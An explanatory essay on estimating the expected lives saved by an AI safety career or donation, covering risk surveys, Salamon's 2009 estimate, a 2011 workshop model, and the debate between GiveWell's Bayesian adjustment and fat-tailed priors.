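# Estimating the expected impact of a career or donation in AI safety

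## The calculation and its terms

Effective altruism is a social movement and field of research whose members try to find the best ways to help others and then act on what they find. Its own introduction, *What are the best ways to help others?*, lists global poverty, animal suffering, pandemics and artificial intelligence among the problems they work on. Members often disagree about which problem matters most. Some use the movement's ideas to decide where to donate, and others to choose a career.

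Many people worry that advanced AI could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Someone who shares this worry and is choosing a career has several options. They can go into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such a catastrophe, perhaps as a researcher or a policy adviser. They can work on another problem, such as malaria. Or they can earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, whether to a health charity or to AI safety.

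These options are hard to compare intuitively. An engineer who pays for mosquito nets can identify a village that received them, while a safety researcher has written some papers to help prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened anyway. Some people in the movement therefore compare the two careers by using multiplication to estimate how many lives each saves.

### The formula

The multiplication has two factors:

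expected lives saved = people at stake × individual risk reduction

The number of people at stake is at least the roughly 8 billion now alive. Some writers add future generations, which makes the number vastly larger. The individual risk reduction is the amount by which one person's work or donation lowers the probability of AI catastrophe. If that probability is 10% without their contribution and 9.99999% with it, the reduction is 0.00001 percentage points, or one in ten million.

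The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5,000 prize has an expected value of $5, although no ticket pays $5. In the career case, either the person's work prevents a catastrophe and saves 8 billion people who would otherwise have died, or it makes no difference and saves no one. The second outcome is almost certain. The calculation also assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that safety work can't make it more likely, and neither assumption is obviously right.

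The formula measures counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. This can be very different from what the person thinks they are doing. GiveWell (2021), an American organisation that evaluates charities, gives an example in its guide to its own estimates. A donor gives $50 to a programme that supplies children with vitamin A. GiveWell directs a much larger pool of other people's money and would have filled that programme's budget first in any case. It now needs $50 less to do so, and it sends that $50 to the next programme on its list, which distributes mosquito nets. The donor meant to fund vitamin A, but the gift in effect pays for $50 more of nets and no additional vitamin A. Jobs raise a similar problem, since an employer who loses one applicant can often hire another.

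The formula also concerns the marginal contribution, which is what one more person or dollar adds, rather than the average over everyone already contributing. GiveWell illustrates the difference with malaria nets. In its example, a charity could spend $1 million in the areas of Nigeria with the most malaria and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million would go to areas with less malaria and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who contributes to the first $1 million saves lives at $5,000 each, and a later donor saves them at $8,000 each.

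### Three probabilities

"The probability" in this calculation may mean any of three numbers, which can differ by a factor of a million.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose the probability of AI catastrophe would be 15% if nobody had ever worked on AI safety, and that the work of ten thousand people lowers it to 10%. One more person is considering joining them.

The baseline risk is the probability of AI catastrophe if the person deciding does nothing about it. Here it is 10%, because it already includes the effect of everyone else's work. The chance that the whole field averts a catastrophe is 5%, the difference between the 15% risk with nobody working on the problem and the 10% baseline. The individual risk reduction is the difference between 10% and the probability with 10,001 people in the field. If R(n) is the risk when n people work on the problem, the baseline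 risk is R(n), the field's contribution is R(0) − R(n), and the individual risk reduction is R(n) − R(n+1).

Only the last of these belongs in the formula. Multiplying 8 billion by the baseline risk gives 800 million expected deaths, which doesn't measure how many of them anyone can prevent. Multiplying by the field's 5% gives 400 million lives saved, but that is the combined effect of ten thousand people.

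A newcomer's impact is their marginal contribution, which can differ from the average. If ten thousand people together lower the risk by five percentage points, the average is one in 200,000 each, or 40,000 lives per career. If the first people to arrive took up the most useful work, the next one adds less than that, perhaps a great deal less. A newcomer who adds a fiftieth of the average lowers the risk by one in ten million.

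### A career that lowers the risk by one in ten million

Take that last figure as the example. One ten-millionth of 8 billion is 800, so the career saves 800 lives in expectation.

Comparing this with earning to give requires an estimate of what it costs to save a life by donation. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the average cost per life saved for four programmes that GiveWell funded between 2022 and 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. The $5,500 figure, the highest of the four, has become something of a standard in effective altruism, and an older introduction to the movement, *What is effective altruism?*, also uses it. Saving 800 lives takes $4.4 million in donations at $5,500 per life, or $2.8 million at $3,500. People in the movement sometimes express the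 value of a career in GiveWell-equivalent dollars, meaning the donation to GiveWell's recommended charities that would save the same expected number of lives.

These prices are also rough, though much less so than the other inputs. GiveWell rounds them up to the nearest $500, and individual grants differ considerably from the average. In March 2024, it funded malaria medicine at an estimated $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. It also expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time.

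Over a forty-year career, $4.4 million is $110,000 a year. A person who believes the one-in-ten-million figure and counts lives this way should therefore prefer the safety job unless they could earn enough elsewhere to give away more than $110,000 every year, which most people could not. The calculation can also start from what a person could donate. Someone who could give $20,000 a year would donate $800,000 over the same forty years and save about 145 lives. The safety career would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by more than about one in 55 million.

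Changing any one factor tenfold changes the value in dollars tenfold:

| Assumptions | Expected lives saved | Donation that saves as many |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people, one in ten million, $5,500 per life | 800 | $4.4 million |
| Individual risk reduction of one in a million | 8,000 | $44 million |
| Individual risk reduction of one in 100 million | 80 | $440,000 |
| 80 billion people at stake | 8,000 | $44 million |
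| 800 million people at stake | 80 | $440,000 |
| $55,000 per life | 800 | $44 million |
| $550 per life | 800 | $440,000 |

Some factors in the table are much more certain than others. Demographers know the world's population to within a few per cent. GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life might be wrong by a factor of two or three. Nobody has measured the individual risk reduction, and one thoughtful person could put it at one in 100,000 and another at one in 100 million. The first would value the career at $440 million and the second at $440,000.

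Because the population is so large, even small probabilities carry great weight. GiveWell directed at least $1.45 billion to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024, which it estimates will save about 340,000 lives. Under the formula, lowering the probability of AI catastrophe by one in 23,500 does as much good as saving those lives.

### Current estimates of the baseline risk

Much of the public argument about AI risk concerns the baseline, under the nickname "p(doom)". There are plenty of estimates, and they disagree wildly.

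In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts asked the question in four wordings, and its *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates, so using the mean in a calculation roughly triples the probability.

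The answer depends heavily on who is asked. The mean estimate from the audience before a public event on the subject at Harvard was 50.5%, though people who attend such events are not a random sample. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes a project with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, even though everyone in both groups had thought about the question.

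The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about a somewhat different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

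Individual researchers have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several statements from this autumn. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The baseline risk is the risk if one particular person does not contribute, and governments may well act even then, so Williams's figure is not a baseline.

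Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that estimates of extinction risk have no data behind them and make guesses look falsely scientific. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN in August that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody has access to an objective probability, but defends subjective ones as useful for setting priorities. This seems right as far as it goes, since a person choosing between careers can't wait for frequency data on human extinction, and will act as if some number were true even if they refuse to name one. But if the probability is a guess, so is the expected number of deaths calculated by multiplying it by 8 billion people.

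The guesses are also hard to compare because their time limits and definitions of doom vary. Time limits are easily misreported. Shendruk at one point restates Hubinger's "within the next decade", written in September 2026, as "by 2030". Definitions matter even more, because the probability and the number of deaths in the formula must describe the same event. A catastrophe that only just passes the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold kills 800 million people, so multiplying its probability by 8 billion would overstate the expected toll tenfold. A permanent loss of human power might kill far fewer people, or none.

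The gap between definitions is wider still in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), where "catastrophic" can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 experts judged each risk twice for the study, once under business as usual and once with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. The risk from AI systems with dangerous capabilities started at 21.5% and was among those five, so the experts thought mitigation would lower it by less than 11.5 percentage points. This comes close to an estimate of what collective effort can do, at least for disasters of that size. It combines the efforts of companies, governments and safety researchers, without separating the share of each.

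None of these surveys includes an estimate of how much one person reduces the risk, and one can't get it by subtracting one survey figure from another. The most precise figure in the 2026 expert panel is 0.08%, for a catastrophe by 2030 with slow progress. One unit in its last digit is one in ten thousand, a thousand times the effect of the career in the example. Even if the panel could forecast the world with and without one particular researcher, its two answers would be the same.

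A high baseline risk doesn't guarantee a large individual effect either. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain because nothing can stop it should put the value of a safety career near zero. The baseline does limit how large the effect can be, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. That limit rarely matters in practice, because even the sceptics' baseline of 0.12% is 12,000 times larger than a reduction of one in ten million.

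The baseline matters more if a person's work removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk exists. If that fraction is one millionth and the baseline is 10%, the career lowers the risk by one in ten million and saves the 800 lives of the example. With the worried specialists' 20% it saves 1,600, and with the sceptics' 0.12% it saves about ten. The 20% and the 0.12% are available from published forecasts, but the one millionth has to come from somewhere else.

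## Salamon's 2009 estimate of eight lives saved per dollar

In October 2009 Anna Salamon tried to produce an estimate of this kind in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a two-day conference in New York about machines more intelligent than people. Salamon was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of future AI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, and it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013 (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) lists Salamon's talk, "How much it matters to know what matters", last on the programme.

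Salamon had also opened the conference, with *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. Salamon argued there that a sufficiently intelligent machine would rearrange the world to suit its goals, that most rearrangements would kill us, and that people would probably survive only if the machine's designers had taken specific care over those goals. The calculation in the closing talk depends on this argument and assigns probabilities to it.

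### Where the 7% came from

A blogger who covered the summit for The New Atlantis (2009) wrote down a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives, and guessed that Salamon meant a 7% chance of the world ending. On that reading, the 7% would be a baseline risk.

The guess seems to have been wrong. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong by someone who had seen the talk, lists the four probabilities that Salamon multiplied. In *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* they are:

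| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds advanced AI, before humanity dies out in some other way | 80% |
| The AI kills everyone, if it has no safeguards | 80% |
| People manage to build the safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% |

The product, 7.68% (7% in the talk), is the chance that work already under way averts a catastrophe. Without safeguards, the first two inputs make the risk 64%. Safeguards arrive 40% of the time, which lowers the risk to about 38%. If current work makes the difference in 30% of the cases where safeguards arrive, the risk without that work would have been about 46%. The 7% is therefore the whole field's contribution, R(0) − R(n) in the notation used earlier, and multiplying it by the population gives 490 million expected lives saved by everyone's combined efforts.

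Salamon then divided this total into amounts that a listener could contribute. She estimated "something like 800 lives" per half day of time and the same number per $100 of funding, according to a commenter who transcribed her words in 2011 under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). The same claim appeared on her slide.

Eight hundred lives per $100 is eight lives per dollar. Eight divided by 7 billion is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, so each dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in a billion. By Salamon's estimate, a $100 donation would save as many lives as the safety researcher in the earlier example saved in forty years. Each life would cost 12.5 cents. Saving a life with mosquito nets costs 44,000 times as much, at GiveWell's current figure of $5,500.

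Dividing 490 million lives by eight per dollar gives a total cost of about $61 million for the effort Salamon had in mind. Dividing by 800 lives per half day gives about 1,200 years of full-time work. The two totals agree if a year of work costs $50,000. These totals are a reconstruction, but "divide it up" was Salamon's own phrase, and it describes an average. An even division assumes that the marginal contribution is just as large. A commenter under *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* wanted the marginal figure instead, writing that the difference one's own actions could make mattered more for a decision.

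### Whether the bargain was robust

Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures. Salamon advised treating it as a first pass and recalculating more carefully if the stakes looked high. Salamon then said that, after conversations with a lot of people, "the bargain seems robust." If AI improved gradually rather than suddenly, the estimate might fall by a factor of ten but would still represent an unprecedented amount of good for the money.

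The warning and the claim are compatible, because a tenfold cut raises the cost per life to only $1.25, and a thousandfold cut raises it to $125, still far below the cost of saving a life with nets. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* shows how little an ordinary recalculation changes. It gives only a 20% chance to the kind of AI that Salamon's inputs suited, which is conceptually clean and quick to develop. It gives 60% to a slow and messy kind, for which it uses somewhat lower inputs. The combined chance that current work saves the world comes to about 3%, a little under half of Salamon's figure.

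But this robustness depends on which input one doubts. Lowering each of the first three probabilities to 10%, which is quite sceptical, would raise the price only to $32 per life. Salamon put the fourth, the chance that current work is what saves us, at 30%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a million. At about one in 150,000, donating would stop being a bargain, even with Salamon's other inputs unchanged. The fourth is also the only probability that concerns what safety work accomplishes, so the case for donating depends on it more than on any belief about AI.

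In September 2013, Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of MIRI, published the figure of eight lives saved per dollar donated to the institute as a quotation from Salamon. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, objected that Kruel had left out the warning, but also disagreed with Salamon's claim of robustness. Salamon agreed with Muehlhauser and partly retracted the estimate, writing that the issue had come to seem more complicated since 2009 and that the estimated impact of a donation was now "lower (though still high)". Salamon would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

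Another commenter thought the exact numbers hardly mattered because the procedure was wrong: Salamon had made up figures and multiplied them to reach a self-serving result. However, Salamon had recommended writing down an estimate even when one can't trust it, which seems sensible because other people can then at least see which number to dispute. This is a weaker justification for telling an audience that the answer would hold up under criticism.

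Much of the 2013 argument was about whether the figure applied to donations to MIRI. A defender of Salamon said that it described the value of a good outcome from advanced AI, and that because MIRI studied only one route to such an outcome, a dollar to MIRI was not equivalent to a dollar towards the whole effort. Others replied that the claim had been on the slide, so it was not a casual aside.

Salamon probably meant the estimate to cover the whole field, but the evidence is mixed. Salamon said "per $100 of funding" without naming a recipient, so Kruel's version is not a quotation. The total of $61 million also suits a field better than one small organisation, whose budget was around $500,000 a year in 2011, judging by a LessWrong commenter's calculation at the time. However, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* treats the 7% as the chance that the institute's own work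 would save the world, and The New Atlantis reports that the talk ended with a call to fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. A listener who heard the estimate from the institute's own researcher, just before a request for money, could hardly have been expected to tell whether it applied to the field or the institute.

### The workshop model of 2011

Two years later, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), a LessWrong post, based a different calculation on a specific thing that money could buy. The post came out of an evening's discussion at a workshop called the Rationality Minicamp, and it makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that if anyone creates an advanced AI, it is because one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, has the key insight. The second is that humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Under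 these assumptions, the way to lower the risk is to persuade as many researchers as possible to take safety seriously. The participants thought that good papers in the right journals would persuade many who were still unconvinced.

The model has three inputs. A is the risk from AI, which the post puts at 10%. R is the fraction of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade, 30%. C is the cost of a paper, $100,000, which is about what a year of a graduate student's work costs. The calculation is:

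risk reduction per dollar = A × R ÷ (100 × C) = 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ $10,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁹

A risk reduction of three in a billion per dollar, multiplied by 7 billion people, is 21 lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten. The totals also give 21. The hundred papers cost $10 million and lower the risk from 10% to 7%, and 3% of 7 billion people is 210 million lives, or 21 per dollar.

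The post is also unclear about A, which it defines as the probability that someone creates an AI but then sets to 10% as "current AI risk". In this model, the two probabilities are equal only if every researcher is careless. If half of them were already careful, a 10% risk would imply a 20% chance of AI, and persuading 30% of the field would remove six percentage points instead of three. One commenter asked where the 10% came from, proposed 0.000001% instead, and preferred to build wells in Africa. With that input, the model gives a cost of about $480,000 per life.

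The post's author found even two lives per dollar so high that it was "instantly suspicious". The author reasoned that the work was an extraordinarily good deal unless the model had left out something that would cut the answer at least a thousandfold (ten thousandfold, with the arithmetic corrected). The author couldn't find such an omission, so resolved to think and write about AI safety, to persuade others that it mattered, and, if ever very rich, to donate to the Singularity Institute.

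### Objections to the workshop model

Commenters soon proposed candidates for the missing factor. The most damaging objection came from Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that stood to receive the money, who therefore had every reason to welcome a high estimate. He argued that persuading a researcher that AI is dangerous doesn't make that researcher able to build a safe one. A safe design might need completely different methods from the one the researcher was about to finish, and the researcher might not be good enough to find them. It is also easy for people to appear concerned, but much harder to get them to abandon an idea they are excited about, and the best one could hope for might be that they retire.

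Persuading a developer to retire doesn't save anybody for long, because another developer is next in line, and a third follows if that one can be persuaded too. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing through a pack of cards until the ace of spades turns up. The little time that persuasion gains is worth something only if other people use it to solve the harder problem of building a safe AI. Yudkowsky wrote that if winning over the leading researcher were enough, the institute should put practically all its effort into publicity and academic outreach.

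This seems right, and it undermines the model's central assumption rather than one of its inputs. Someone who was at the original discussion replied that the participants had considered these complications, and that the complications made the estimate too high, but not by orders of magnitude. On this view, a safety-conscious researcher would hand the project over to experts in safe design. That helps only if the experts exist and know what to do, and the $10 million for persuasive papers doesn't include the cost of training them.

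Another participant criticised the random draw because companies and armies compete, and projects that skip precautions move faster, so the first to succeed is more likely to be reckless than a randomly chosen researcher. The same commenter saw a problem with assuming that safety is easy for anyone who cares about it. If it is that easy, any group sophisticated enough to build advanced AI would probably take the precautions anyway once it saw that it was getting close, and the papers would have very little counterfactual impact.

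One reader also questioned the value of the hundred papers, asking what an eleventh would add after ten had warned that AI is dangerous. Another replied that there were plenty of related topics to write about, such as the stability of particular ways of giving a machine goals. In a further comment on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a reader attributed the missing factor of a thousand to the word "safety" itself, arguing that care protects a laboratory from acid or a virus because people understand those hazards, whereas nobody understands a general AI in that way.

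A commenter called GuySrinivasan tried to quantify these corrections, describing some of the numbers as crazy. GuySrinivasan cut the estimate about tenfold for the chance that another developer would build AI first, and about thirtyfold more because researchers who believe in safety might not practise it successfully. The second correction assumed that only 2% of the persuaded researchers would have even a 50% chance of success, and that most would have about 1%. Together the corrections divide the estimate by 300, which reduces the correct figure of 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or one life for about $14.

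That is still almost 400 times cheaper than mosquito nets. So the objections show that the workshop's estimate was badly inflated, but not that the money would do more good elsewhere. It is less clear how much this should reassure a donor. The participants had discussed the model for an evening before one of them published it, and readers commenting on the post still found a factor of 300 that they had missed. There may well be others. According to another comment, the Singularity Institute didn't endorse the model, which was the work of a couple of participants.

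### Whether a prior should rule out such figures

Salamon's estimate came up again in the comments on the institute's 2011 appeal, which offered to match donations up to a total of $125,000. Peter Wildeford, a prospective donor, called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and promised to give to the institute if the estimate was true. Another commenter thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation that produced such a number was probably wrong.

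One commenter replied that the number looks less strange as a probability. At one in a billion per dollar, doubling the institute's budget for a year would have about a one in 2,000 chance of averting human extinction. The commenter didn't find that obviously crazy, but wouldn't credit an organisation with that high a chance just because it said it worked on extinction. Someone else had independently arrived at a similar figure and doubted that any credible method could produce an estimate even ten times lower.

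A sceptic replied that one's prior, the belief held before seeing the estimate, should give a figure like eight lives per dollar a low probability, so believing it would take much more evidence than a sketchy argument provides. GiveWell published a formal version of this objection the same year. The sceptic added that believing sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions is a bad policy in general, and asked what made this one different. An opponent replied, "My prior contains no such provisions". The opponent wrote that there are many possible worlds in which a small effort has a disproportionate effect, and that from the outside they don't look so unlikely. The opponent also argued that anyone suspicious of unusual effectiveness should spell out the reasons and see how strongly they apply to this case.

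One reason is the record of similar estimates. In 2009, the year of Salamon's talk, the philosopher Peter Singer was telling people that $200 could save a life, and GiveWell expected one of its recommended charities to do it for under $1,000. GiveWell now estimates between $3,500 and $5,500. The earlier global health estimates were too optimistic by a factor of perhaps four to thirty, though inflation explains some of the difference. Health charities can at least count the children they reach. Nobody can count anything comparable for AI, so estimates there are unlikely to have smaller errors. This is a good reason to cut Salamon's figure heavily, but it doesn't by itself justify cutting it by a factor of 44,000.

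The sceptic also thought that, even with unlimited funding, research might lower the total risk of extinction by only about one percentage point. The opponent thought this too confident. To take invented numbers, a 5% chance that the field could remove twenty percentage points is already worth one percentage point in expectation. But even a reduction of one percentage point would be worth 70 million lives in a population of 7 billion, and saving that many with mosquito nets would cost $385 billion. A field that achieved this for less would still be the better buy on average, so the sceptic's case depended on the true figure being far below 1%. The sceptic thought it might be, because people are very bad at estimating small probabilities, and the 1% "could very easily be a gross overestimate".

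## GiveWell's 2011 objection to taking rough estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, set out the formal version of this objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011). He did not object to maximising expected value, but argued that if an estimate is very rough and spectacularly high, the true value is probably much lower. This applies even to honest estimates that are as likely to be too low as too high.

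Karnofsky opposed a method he called "explicit expected value". Its users multiply several guesses to estimate how much good a dollar does, admit that the result is extremely rough, and use it anyway because the errors could go either way. They may then make a cautious-looking adjustment, such as assuming that the charity wastes 75% of its money, and find that the estimate is still huge. One of his examples was the argument that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough to give them a higher expected value than other charities.

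Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell disliked taking rough estimates literally before he had a mathematical argument against it, because it gives a wild guess the same weight as a careful measurement. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and also guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. By this method, he should leave the child and fund the research. The method also gives charities a reason to be vague. If donors choose the highest estimate, a charity gains nothing by disclosing details that might lower its own.

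### Restaurants and beer

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, despite its lower average.

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled such cases with a formula that in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. The formula would give the new restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97 stars, and the older one 4.70.

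This is a Bayesian adjustment, which moves an estimate towards what one believed beforehand, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. The imaginary reviews represent the prior belief that a beer is probably about average. They largely determine the adjusted rating of a beer with three real reviews, but have little effect on one with 200.

Using ten imaginary reviews is a judgement call. Karnofsky recalled that BeerAdvocate had once used a larger number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched. For the two restaurants the choice hardly matters, since even one imaginary review puts the older restaurant ahead. The adjustment is harder for charities, because nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar. For a deworming charity, it isn't even clear whether to use the average of other deworming charities, of health charities, or of everything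 people spend on helping others.

### The formula and a worked case

An estimate of a charity's impact has no number of reviews attached, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to write up a more general version. It uses two normal distributions, or bell curves. One describes the prior, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. The other describes the likely error in the estimate m, with standard deviation s. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

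adjusted estimate = (m₀/s₀² + m/s²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Doubling an estimate's standard deviation therefore cuts its weight to a quarter.

Karnofsky's charts use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10, which is ten times as far from the average as an ordinary good option. If the standard deviation of the estimate's error is 0.5, the adjusted value is 8. If it is 1, the same as the prior's, the adjusted value is 5. If it is 10, so that the true value could easily be zero, the adjusted value is 0.1, barely above the prior mean.

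### Why a larger claim can count for less

Rough estimates of enormous benefits tend to have enormous errors. Karnofsky therefore considered an estimate of X whose error also has a standard deviation of X. With the same prior, the formula becomes:

(0 + X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

For large X this is just under 1/X, so the adjusted value shrinks as the claim grows. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common practice of supposing that the calculation has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and multiplying the claim by 0.0001:

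| Claim (X) | Bayesian adjustment | Multiplying by 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The fixed discount is severe for small claims, but anyone can overcome it by making a larger claim, which is what makes Pascal's mugging possible. Under the Bayesian adjustment, making a larger claim lowers the adjusted estimate.

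This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error were 10 whatever the claim, the adjusted value would be X/101, which always rises with the claim. The result also assumes a single estimate. In November 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* continued the argument, and Karnofsky advised looking for several independent lines of evidence. Under the formula, ten independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, raise the adjusted value from 0.1 to 0.9, and a hundred raise it to 5. This holds only if the estimates are independent. If a hundred people multiply the same guesses, their results count as one estimate.

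### A prior that nobody writes down

Karnofsky didn't intend donors to apply this formula to real charities. He thought his intuition drew on far more experience than he could list, and that a written prior would leave most of it out. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others criticise it, though he conceded that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what you want. Amodei agreed in the comments that the mathematics was meant to show that raw estimates mislead, and that it would be much harder to use in an actual calculation.

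A former GiveWell analyst found this unconvincing in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst argued that one can calculate with a prior without justifying it, as long as one can draw its curve. If Karnofsky couldn't draw his, the analyst wrote, perhaps his intuitions weren't a prior, and he was recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. I think that's a fair description of the practice. The formula can still show which way to move an estimate, but how far to move it depends on the curve that Karnofsky declined to draw.

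### Kaas's reply

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a detailed reply that MIRI paid for in 2013, Steven Kaas argued that Karnofsky's result comes almost entirely from the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, which means that the probability of extreme values falls very quickly. Under Karnofsky's prior, a true value of 10 is less likely than a true value of 0 by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so someone with that prior has practically ruled out extraordinary charities before looking at any.

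Yudkowsky had made a related point under the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. In the chart where the prior and the estimate are equally precise, the two curves barely overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong. He thought it strange to settle on 5, which both make very unlikely, and better to admit confusion and look for the mistake.

Kaas tested the thin-tailed prior against history, using an argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, only one charity in tens of thousands should be more than four standard deviations above the middle, and one in hundreds of billions more than seven, so a gap of that size should practically never occur. Shulman also argued that such priors have an absurd implication, that an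 assumption about donations can show humanity is doomed. If humanity has a good chance of a long future, then some precautions, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely valuable. A thin-tailed prior rules out immensely valuable charities, so it implies that humanity has no such chance.

Another of Kaas's tests uses an imaginary coin that always lands heads if the enormous stakes are real and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Someone who started with odds of e⁵⁰ to one against the stakes being real would need 72 heads in a row just to reach even odds.

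Kaas then asked how sceptical a donor would have to be of Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar to prefer international aid, which Kaas took to save a life for about $1,000. If the estimate is either right or worthless, aid is the better choice only when the estimate has less than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. Kaas thought it overconfident to put the chance that low. But this calculation leaves out the most likely possibility, which is that the work does some good and the estimate is thousands of times too high.

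### What a fat-tailed prior changes

In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Wealth is distributed this way, with some people a million times richer than others, whereas height has thin tails, and nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. The impact of charities could plausibly follow either pattern, or something in between.

Kaas suggested a Pareto distribution, a common fat-tailed curve, in which the worst charity saves 10 lives per million dollars and the fraction saving at least X lives is (10/X)^1.5. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Kaas pointed out that finding one charity in a million is easier than it sounds, because most of the others, such as donkey sanctuaries, aren't trying to save the most human lives and are easy to dismiss.

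Kaas didn't calculate an adjusted estimate, but this prior does give one. If an estimate M is typically wrong by some factor, and σ is the natural logarithm of that factor, the adjusted value is roughly M × e^(−σ²), as long as the result stays well above the minimum of 10. For estimates typically wrong by a factor of ten, this divides M by about 200. The divisor doesn't depend on the size of M, so an estimate ten times larger still has an adjusted value ten times larger, which is the opposite of Karnofsky's result.

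The table below applies three priors to Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar. In all three, the median charity spends about $63,000 per life saved and one charity in a thousand spends $1,000 or less. The priors differ only in shape. The log-normal prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and its tails are thicker than one of the other priors' and thinner than the other's. "Wrong by a factor of 10" means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth in either direction. For the normal prior, the error is at least as large as the estimate.

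| Prior | Wrong by a factor of 10 | Wrong by a factor of 30 | Wrong by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $63,000 per life | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| Log-normal | $1,200 | $4,900 | $9,900 |
| Pareto | $25 | $1,800 | $10,000 |

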